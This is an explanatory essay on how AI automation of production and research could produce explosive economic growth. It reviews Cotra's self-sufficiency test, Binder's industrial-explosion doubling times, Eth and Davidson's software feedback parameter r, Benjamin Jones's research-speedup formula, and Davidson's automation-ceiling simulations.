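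The assumption that land's share of income stays constant matters because, if nothing can make up for a lack of land, that share rises toward 100 percent and output reaches a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is close. Natural resources' small share of income shows no clear upward trend, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

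### What a closed chain contains

In the equations, a single letter stands for all the machines. A real closed chain would include everything needed to build, power and repair them. Ajeya Cotra set a strict test in January 2026 with a definition of self-sufficient AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems and their equipment are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human being had suddenly died. Cotra's examples suggest that the chain would have to include at least these parts:

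| Part of the chain | Work machines would have to do |
|---|---|
| Mines | Extract high-purity quartz for chips, along with metals and other raw materials |
| Chip plants | Make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build the lithography machines that do the etching |
| Power | Build and maintain power stations and the grid |
| Construction | Put up data centres and factories |
| Robot plants | Make the robots that do the physical work, including their motors and sensors |
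| Repair | Replace worn parts everywhere, including in the repair robots |

To pass the test, AI must actually do the work, not just be able to do it. If AI could direct robots to repair the power grid but people still did the repairs, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, but expects a confusing period beforehand. AI would do most of the research and many robots would be at work, but nobody would be sure how replaceable the remaining people were.

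Self-sufficiency is a stricter test than economic growth requires. Self-sufficient AI would have to find new materials when old ones ran out and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms, all without human help. An economy could grow by 30 percent a year for a decade without AI that could do any of that. It could also keep some of its human workers, as long as the amount of work they had to do didn't increase with output.

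Holden Karnofsky, who later started the project that led to Binder's series, considered full automation the weakest point in his earlier argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he concedes that if AI could do 99 percent of what scientific and technological progress requires, the remaining 1 percent might hold back the rest. He replies that extreme automation of a fairly small set of activities could be enough. AI might only need to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant.

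Making the few products on Karnofsky's list involves many tasks. Robots need motors, for example, and many of those motors need strong magnets. TNW's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* (2026) describes the German company Schaeffler, which makes robot joints and plans to use thousands of robots in its own plants. A joint assembled in Germany still contains a magnet refined in China. Automating the assembly plant would still leave the refinery and the mine that supplies it to be automated.

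The online essay *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* (2026), whose author has worked as a manufacturing engineer, supports Karnofsky's view. It describes an automated core of mining and manufacturing that makes most of its own equipment and buys the few things it can't make, such as semiconductors. Growing this core tenfold would not require ten times as many lawyers or doctors. One reader objected that almost every industry depends on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples, usually through several routes, so a core that made all of them at competitive prices would have to be at least as large as a big country's economy. The author accepted that the core would be very big but expected it to be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, most of which serves consumers.

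The two sides disagree less than it seems. A closed chain can leave out childcare, hairdressing and most of retail, which employ many people, but little of heavy industry. Binder finds that an economy growing as fast as possible would mostly produce machinery, materials, energy and factories, so it wouldn't matter whether AI could replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The hard part would be automating industrial work, including the repairs and reconfiguration that people still do in lights-out factories. Buying semiconductors from outside would postpone part of the problem, but the chain could then grow only as fast as its suppliers unless it found substitutes.

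### How fast the machines could double

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, by Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives one of the most detailed estimates of how fast such a chain could grow. It combines US input-output tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. It then uses a method that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1945 to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if they reinvest all their output. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

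| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours and reinvest everything | 75% | 1.2 years |
| Factories run as they would in an emergency | 120% | 11 months |
| Mining needs twice the equipment, and new equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 2.2 years |

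Binder says the result is similar to earlier estimates that also assume full automation. One of these is a 2025 analysis of an industrial explosion by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The cost of robots makes little difference to how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the work of about four full-time employees, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would still double in just over two years at present operating hours.

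Existing robots are nowhere near working around the clock. If robots cost the same but worked only as many hours as Figure's did at BMW, each hour of their work would cost six or seven times what Binder assumes, which is still within the pessimistic case. The larger uncertainty is whether robots will be able to do all the necessary work at any price.

An economy that began with today's factories couldn't grow this fast at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Part 2 of the series models the shift toward making machines, using the output of electricity and other utilities to measure the economy's physical size. If the economy reinvests up to half of its output and new capacity takes six months to build, utilities' output doubles in 4.3 years (an average of 17 percent growth a year) and doubles again in another 2.3 years (35 percent a year). With 30 percent reinvested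 and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, or about 11 percent a year. So even in Binder's model, full automation would bring double-digit growth at first and explosive growth only several years later.

A slow start would delay the process less than one might expect. In a simpler calculation, investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP a year, and after about twelve if they invest 0.1 percent. Investing less than a hundredth as much delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the smaller sector catches up by doubling a few more times.

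*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* drops the assumption that production methods stay the same. Without people, factories need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. Equipment that lasts for decades is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, so cheaper machines that wear out sooner would be better. Some old methods might return. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap. Binder's central estimate with changes like these is a doubling time of four to eight months.

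All of these figures depend on full automation having already happened, and on a planner or a well-functioning market directing investment to the right industries. The person who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is too strong, because an economist could accept full automation and still expect people to consume most of the gains or governments to restrict the robots. Still, Binder's numbers make it hard to argue that present-day production methods are too slow for explosive growth.

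### The objection that building is slow

Experience with real factories gives reasons for doubt. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 Tesla had not announced any verified robots from its new production line for Optimus, its humanoid. Elon Musk had predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. He told analysts that everything in the robot was new and that no supply chain for it existed.

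The highest historical growth rates are also well below 30 percent a year. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production by about 14 percent a year between 2004 and 2007. Both figures come from *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, by an engineer who builds AI systems and thinks much faster growth is possible despite these precedents.

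The engineer's main argument is that skilled labour accounts for much of the cost of equipment. An MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, largely because specialists make its magnet in small numbers, using equipment that other specialists also made in small numbers. If AI made skilled work almost free, such machines would be much cheaper to produce. South Korea and China built quickly, but they still had to train and pay their builders, so their records are weak evidence about how fast an economy without this constraint could grow.

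Erdil and Besiroglu add that people who expect physical limits to prevent explosive growth rarely say how much growth those limits would allow. A solar panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used, so an economy that ran entirely on solar power and used as much electricity per unit of output as before couldn't grow by more than about 100 percent a year. That limit is more than three times the threshold for explosive growth.

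Construction delays can be measured against the same threshold. Part 3 of Binder's series gives a formula for a simple economy that reinvests everything, where λ is the growth rate with continuous compounding, A is again how many machines a machine builds in a year (after replacing worn-out ones), and τ is the delay before a new machine starts work:

λ = A × e^(−λτ)

Growth of 30 percent a year requires each machine to build 0.44 machines a year if the delay is two years, and 0.97 if it is five. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, so delays alone wouldn't rule out explosive growth.

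Construction delays matter much more for the fastest forecasts. With a six-month delay and A at 1, the economy doubles in about a year. Making the machines ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to about three months. The time needed to build machines is therefore a good reason to doubt that the economy could double every few weeks, but a weak reason to doubt that it could grow by 30 percent a year.

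Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the number of humanoid robots has been doubling quickly, but that this trend is probably anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than productive work. Part 2 of Binder's series cites Epoch AI's finding that more established kinds of robots have doubling times of 10 to 16 months. That is fast enough to match Binder's main estimate, but the growth would have to continue for much longer and at a much larger scale.

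Computer chips may be a more serious bottleneck than robots. In the discussion of Part 1, a reader argued that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year could be very hard, since the industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the tables. This concession is important because an input's share of costs shows how much it matters at today's prices and quantities, not how fast its production can grow. If only a few suppliers can make an essential machine, such as the most advanced lithography equipment, spending more may not increase its supply much for years.

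Binder also considers the case where people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then rise about twentyfold before the number of workers limited it, just as it could rise tenfold if machines did 90 percent of the work. At one doubling a year, a twentyfold rise would take a little over four years. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks in that time. If it didn't, the number of workers would again limit production, at about twenty times today's level.

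## Automating research while people still do the production

Binder's machines multiply without any new inventions. The main rival view starts from the opposite assumption, that machines do the inventing while people still do the production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a strong version of this view. On that version, robotics may take longer and regulation may slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but once AI can do AI research, automated engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

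Automated research could raise growth directly, by making each worker more productive, or indirectly, by producing machines that replace workers. Only the direct route would bring very high growth while people still do the production.

### How research becomes growth

Growth theorists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

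Here R is research input, such as the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant. λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If λ is 1 and β is 3, then once technology has doubled, the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research.

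In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio in 2020 at about one third for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, research input has to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to grow by 1 percent a year.

A one-off increase in research therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. In the table below, technology grows by 1 percent a year until research input jumps to a new level and stays there. The ratio λ/β is one third throughout.

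| Research input | Growth per year, first decade (λ = 1) | Growth per year, second decade (λ = 1) | Growth per year, first decade (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 100 times | 12% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 times | 21% | 2.3% | 12% |

Output would grow somewhat faster than technology, because firms would also buy more equipment. So research alone could in principle bring a decade of double-digit growth, but only if research input rose very suddenly and by a very large amount.

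Such a rise is conceivable. The human brain performs roughly 10^15 computations per second, according to an estimate that Trammell and Korinek use. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years.

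### The feedback threshold

Once machines do the research, research input can grow along with technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that such feedback is not new, since better chips already run the tools engineers use to design chips. The question is whether the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose technology doubles while production still needs workers. Each worker produces twice as much, so output doubles, which is enough to buy twice as many research machines. If λ is 1, twice as many machines do twice as much research. But if β is 3, steady growth would take eight times as much research, so growth slows. If β is 1, twice as much research is just enough to keep growth steady. If β is below 1, growth accelerates and output becomes infinite in finite time. In general, this explosion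 happens when λ/β is greater than 1.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that the economy-wide ratio of one third is far too low for automating research alone to sustain even steady exponential growth if the population stayed constant. With population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

But the ratio comes from data on human researchers, and machines might do better. Members of a human research team exchange information slowly, while a larger budget could pay for a single larger AI system that considers more ideas at once. Firms could also copy the best AI researcher instead of hiring less and less able people. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the ratio would be about three fifths if researchers' average ability had not fallen as more were hired.

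Fields differ even more. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which suggests a ratio of about 5 if progress elsewhere contributed nothing. Trammell and Korinek therefore think automating research is more likely than automating production to affect long-run growth only moderately, but also more likely to have an effect more explosive than any they find for production.

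### A feedback loop inside AI software

AI software might cross the threshold first, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers without new factories. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research while hardware stayed fixed. Epoch AI said in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research, though AI companies report that using AI already speeds up their work.

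Eth and Davidson begin with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers after two months, and four after the next doubling. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
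|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up, and all further doublings fit into eight months |

The key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in the equation for ideas, so the threshold is again 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

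If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to how fast leading AI systems were improving in 2025, including the gains from growing hardware. Progress would then slow further. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and mathematically software becomes infinitely good within three months. Physical limits would stop progress before then, though nobody knows how far above human ability those limits lie.

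The evidence on r comes from several areas of computing:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, and its plausible range, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. It measures research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent a year.

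Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upward for two reasons. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as giving a trained model better tools, and AI becomes more capable as well as cheaper to run. They think each of these could as much as double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists measuring the returns to research outside periods of steady growth, as in an intelligence explosion, as an open question.

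### Why the software loop might stall

The estimates of r all come from years when researchers had increasing computing power for experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computers. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally, and both grew at the same rate while r measured 1.4. If the number of AI researchers now grows but the number of experiments stays fixed, the effective r is half that, 0.7, and progress slows down. If better software also reduces the computing power needed per experiment at the same pace, the number of experiments grows too, and the effective r returns to 1.4. The result therefore depends on whether useful experiments need less computing power as AI improves.

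Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could get more out of limited computing power. They could prepare experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear and learn more from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But the most informative experiments may require models close in size to the newest ones, which keep growing. The computing power used to train leading systems has also risen about fourfold a year since 2010, much faster than the number of researchers in the image-recognition data. Adjusting for computing power would therefore lower r by more than in the example, and the compute objection is strong enough to make it unclear whether r is above or below 1.

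Another objection is to the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper finds this implausible and distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If an AI can't choose a promising experiment, running more copies of it on the same computing power would not make up for that.

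Training new models also often takes months. More efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, as they have before, or developers could use the gains to train larger models in the same time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that once research is fast enough, the length of this development cycle limits how quickly progress can feed back into further research. In its model, rising difficulty can also end a period of acceleration by pushing the process back below the threshold.

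Even a software explosion would not by itself cause explosive economic growth, since the weak-link formula implies that infinitely productive software would add little to output. Better AI would add much more if it could take over work that software doesn't do today, or if it sped up research in other fields.

### Several technologies at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models innovation as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In this model, higher output also increases research budgets. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

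A simplified case with two technologies, software and chips, shows how this works. Better software and better chips both allow more AI researchers to run for the same money. Suppose AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, people do the rest, and σ is 1 between research tasks. The condition for explosive growth is then:

r(software) + f × r(chips) > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, the software loop by itself dies out. But if r is 5 for chips and AI does 5 percent of chip research, the sum is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, just above the threshold. A little automation in a field with high returns to research can therefore make up for weak returns elsewhere. Sharing ideas between organisations has a similar effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that improvements can amplify themselves across a group of developers even when no single developer's feedback loop is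 strong enough to sustain itself.

The feedback through research budgets lowers the threshold further. When technology improves, the economy also accumulates more machines, some of which can do research. Trammell and Korinek give the condition for fully automated research in an economy where σ is 1 between machines and workers:

λ/β > 1 − capital share

With a capital share of one third, the returns to research must exceed two thirds, rather than 1, for growth to explode. That is slightly above Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of three fifths. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of one third, growth explodes only if the capital share exceeds two thirds, so most of production would have to be automated too. This is a good reason to treat the automation of research and production as complements, because as machines do more of the production, weaker returns to research are enough to make growth explode.

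The simulation by Davidson and colleagues produces a much more dramatic result, a finite-time explosion within six years, if AI does all software research and the other sectors are 5 percent automated. They based the simulation on trends in AI progress and describe it as simple. The 5 percent figure is not a general requirement, because the share of research that AI has to do depends on how fast ideas become harder to find in each field.

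The effect of automating research also depends on how easily AI's work can replace the work left to people. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, as they do in production. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. People can move to the remaining tasks, but this relieves the bottleneck only as long as machines keep taking over more of them. In this case, the model describes research that is moving toward full automation, even if people still do nearly all the production.

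### Slow tasks within research

How much AI speeds up research before it can do every task depends on which tasks remain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones models a laboratory with a fixed budget. The pace of progress in his model depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how well it does them, and how easily those tasks can make up for the others.

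If AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks, the formula for the pace of progress has a simple upper limit. Compared with a laboratory where people do everything, research can speed up by at most:

(1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1 − σ))

where γ is the share of tasks AI does and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The exponent is higher by 1 than in the weak-link formula for output, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more people for the remaining tasks.

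| Share of research tasks AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

If AI does half of all research tasks, even infinite intelligence makes research only two to four times as fast. Assuming economy-wide returns to research and λ = 1, that speedup would raise technology growth to 1.6 to 2.7 percent a year over the following decade. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the same calculation gives 4.7 to 12 percent. Automating research alone could therefore bring double-digit growth for a while, but only if AI did nearly all the research.

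Making AI smarter at a given set of tasks speeds up research less and less. Benjamin Jones shows that a 1 percent improvement in AI speeds up research by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending, or 0.2 percent if that share is 20 percent. The gains diminish because Baumol's cost disease shrinks the machines' share as AI improves.

The formula probably overstates the possible speed-up in fields where more money can't shorten delays. A laboratory testing a cancer drug can pay for more patients in a trial, but it still has to wait five years to learn whether they survive that long. Economists may have to wait for a government office to approve their use of data. Software research has fewer such delays, which is one reason people who expect an explosion usually expect it to begin there.

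Adding more researchers can also stop helping because discoveries build on one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models implausibly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions. But when one experiment depends on the results of another, even a million extra researchers can't start it until those results are in. The article still argues that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

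Economists have also proposed limits that come from companies' incentives rather than from the research itself. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which a company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one appears. If AI produces inventions ever faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, and companies have less reason to invest. In one such model, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, partly automating research slows growth. The argument applies most to private companies that sell a single product, and less to governments or to AI companies that expect to use their own inventions to make the next ones.

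### The effect by 2030

Faster innovation may add very little to output over the next few years. Korinek and colleagues find that it raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030 in all three of their scenarios, even when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. They explain that physical tasks still limit research.

In the model, the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so AI raises research input by the same percentage as GDP. If AI makes GDP 5 percent higher, technology grows by slightly less than 1.05 percent a year instead of 1 percent. In the extreme scenario, research input is about 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. If it stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

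In the model, faster research makes every worker more productive, but it doesn't improve AI or allow it to take over more tasks, so the model leaves out the feedback that matters most to Eth and Davidson. The scenarios' assumptions about AI already include any gains from AI improving itself. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore can't produce explosive growth driven by research, and call its estimate of the effect of innovation "likely a lower bound".

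Tying research to GDP may also understate how useful AI is to researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite a ranking of 11 occupational groups in which scientists and researchers are the most exposed to language models. If AI raised research input tenfold instead of by a third, the equation for ideas would give a far larger effect within a few years. Anton Korinek co-authored the scenarios, the innovation-network model and the review with Trammell. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about feedback and cover different periods. The small effect by 2030 is compatible with a large one once AI can do nearly all research.

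### Broad automation or research first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think research will matter less than many AI company leaders expect. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they note that three of the five ways Dario Amodei expects AI to benefit humanity involve research, in biology, neuroscience and economics. They argue that AI will contribute more to the economy by doing the ordinary work most people do than by doing research.

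Part of their case is that research and development has historically contributed only about 20 percent of labour productivity growth. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, research accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that. Making research ten times as productive would then add 3.6 points a year at first, and less as ideas became harder to find. Automating ordinary work has no such limit, because machines that do what workers do can multiply as output grows.

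The historical share probably understates what research contributes. Growth accounting credits the growth from new machines to investment, though firms often buy them because someone has invented a better one. Without new inventions, the returns on more of the same equipment would fall and investment would slow. But some growth comes from workers learning on the job and firms copying each other's methods, which more laboratories would not necessarily speed up.

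Research is also hard to automate separately from the rest of the economy. Scientists operate equipment, supervise people, buy materials and negotiate with partners. An AI that could do all of this could do many other jobs too. AI research is an exception because most of it happens on computers, so it is the field that AI could most plausibly automate while people still run the factories.

The best reply to Erdil and Barnett is that better AI would speed up the broad automation they consider valuable. Trammell and Korinek note that machines that can do every production task are possible in principle, so faster research would bring them sooner. A burst of research that would otherwise fade could then lead to permanently faster growth, because machines could build more machines. In that case, automated research would set off the faster growth, but much of the growth would still come from automating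 production.

Jones and Tonetti's uncertain estimates suggest that new ideas raised output in the past largely by letting machines do more tasks and do them better. If so, research can't keep raising output for long without also automating more of the production chain.

A lack of data from production may also limit research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI advanced quickly partly because developers could train it on the vast amount of text on the internet, and that further advances may require recording what people learn on the job. Virtual engineers could design a repair robot on a computer, but they would discover many of its faults only after it had worked in real factories. If progress depends on such experience, research can speed up only as fast as the economy supplies it, and using AI widely in production becomes part of automating research.

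## How fast growth can be while people still do part of the work

Growth depends on both how much work machines take over and how quickly they do it. By Jones's latest estimate, AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent. Conversable Economist expects a change of that size to take a few decades. A 19 percent gain would add 0.9 percentage points a year to growth if it took twenty years, and 9 points a year if it took two.

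### How much work machines must take over

At 30 percent a year, output rises 13.8-fold in ten years. Solving the weak-link gain formula for the cost share s gives the part of the economy that would have to become infinitely productive for output to rise by a factor of G:

s = 1 − G^(−(1 − σ)/σ)

The table applies this to three growth rates. The figures are rough calculations, not published estimates, and they leave out the extra machines that a growing economy would build.

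| Growth per year for ten years | Rise in output | Cost share needed, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 89% | 61% | 38% |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 99.8% | 93% | 73% |

With σ at 0.3, a decade of explosive growth would require nearly full automation. With σ at 2/3, near the middle of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, more than a quarter of the economy could remain unautomated.

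These requirements are too strict, because workers and capital would both adjust. Suppose every displaced worker moves to the tasks people still do, and investors keep adding machines until the return on them is back to normal. Output then rises by a factor of:

G = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here h is the share of today's human work, measured by its cost, that people still do. Benjamin Jones's formula for the speed of research has the same form. Ten years of 30 percent growth would now require machines to take over 84 percent of human work if σ is 0.3, 73 percent if σ is 0.5 and 58 percent if σ is 2/3. Ten years of 10 percent growth would require them to take over 49, 38 or 27 percent, respectively.

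Investment probably couldn't keep up with 30 percent growth, though. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Keeping that ratio while output grew by 30 percent a year would require investment of 3.5 × (0.30 + 0.05), or about 1.2 times total output. At 10 percent growth, it would require about half of output. Unless each machine produced much more than it does now, the share of work that machines must take over would lie between the two sets of figures.

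The percentage of tasks automated also depends on which tasks are counted. Jones and Tonetti count all the tasks that people could do in principle, and estimate that machines already did 81 percent of them in 2023. Most forecasts about AI count only the tasks people do now. If AI took over 40 percent of those, Jones and Tonetti's figure would rise only from 81 to 89 percent.

### A ceiling on automation in Davidson's model

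In 2023 Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model, which models how AI could automate the economy. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it is built around three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In the model, the share of tasks AI can do depends on the computing power used in the largest training run so far, adjusted for better algorithms. Displaced workers move at once to tasks that have not yet been automated. Once a training run is large enough, AI can do every task.

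*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a post from the same year, drops the assumption that AI eventually does everything. It argues that growth depends on the work AI actually does, not the work it could do. People may keep some jobs for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Several state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have an AI give a lawyer instructions in court. Expensive buildings still employ doormen, although automatic doors are common. Governments may never hand over the work of judges and politicians to AI.

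The post therefore caps the share of tasks AI can take over and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Automation stops permanently when it reaches the cap.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output | Years of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037, without end |
| 99% | 81% | from 2037 to 2100 |
| 95% | 71% | from 2037 to 2084 |
| 90% | 60% | from 2038 to 2072 |
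| 80% | 44% | from 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | from 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | from 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

In this model, double-digit growth requires AI to take over somewhere between 20 and 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth requires somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. The model's dates reflect what seemed plausible in 2023. With an 80 percent ceiling on automation, growth peaks at 44 percent in a single year and is slower for much of the fast period.

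The post doesn't give the value of σ behind these results, but σ must be below 1, because the slowest-growing task determines growth in the long run. The gains from automation depend heavily on the exact value. If machines became infinitely productive at 80 percent of human work, and workers and capital fully adjusted, output would rise about tenfold with σ at 0.3 but 125-fold with σ at 2/3. A lower σ in the model would make the fast period shorter, slower or both.

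The post also includes a milder case in which AI can eventually do everything, but some tasks, possibly including robotics, need far more computing power than the rest. The table shows the results if AI needs a thousand, a million or a billion times as much computing power to master all the tasks in a difficult group.

| Share of tasks that are difficult | Extra computing power needed | Peak growth | Double-digit growth starts | Years from then to full automation |
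|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 109% | 2035 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 59% | 2037 | 6 |
| 30% | 1,000 times | 56% | 2037 | 8 |
| 50% | 1,000 times | 75% | 2038 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 million times | 59% | 2037 | 9 |
| 30% | 1 million times | 35% | 2037 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 million times | 45% | 2038 | 16 |
| 10% | 1 billion times | 60% | 2037 | 15 |
| 30% | 1 billion times | 35% | 2037 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 billion times | 37% | 2038 | 41 |

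The case with no difficult tasks grows faster than the earlier table's case without a ceiling, probably because the post also changed how early automation proceeds. Double-digit growth never ends in any of these cases, because AI keeps mastering tasks until none are left.

If a tenth of the tasks are difficult to automate, growth peaks at about 60 percent, regardless of how much computing power those tasks need. The peak comes while AI is taking over the other nine tenths, so the fastest growth can end years before full automation. If half the tasks are difficult and need a billion times as much computing power as the rest, double-digit growth begins 41 years before full automation.

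Computing power is the only obstacle to automation in these simulations, which probably makes physical work look easier to automate than it is. One reader of the post pointed out that a better AI lawyer may need only a software update, while a better robot for building cars could take decades to reach every factory.

### Double-digit growth without robots

Korinek and colleagues leave out robots. In their extreme scenario, GDP growth still reaches 15.4 percent a year by the start of 2030, when AI does 30 percent of the work people did before, or about half of all cognitive work.

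| Scenario at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does on its own | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

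Much of the 15 percent growth comes from how quickly AI takes over tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of labour tasks follows an S-shaped curve from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent three and a half years later. The curve implies a rise from 17 to 30 percent in 2029 alone. Past automation was far slower, with machines taking over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The 15 percent figure also applies only to the fastest year. GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 percent a year.

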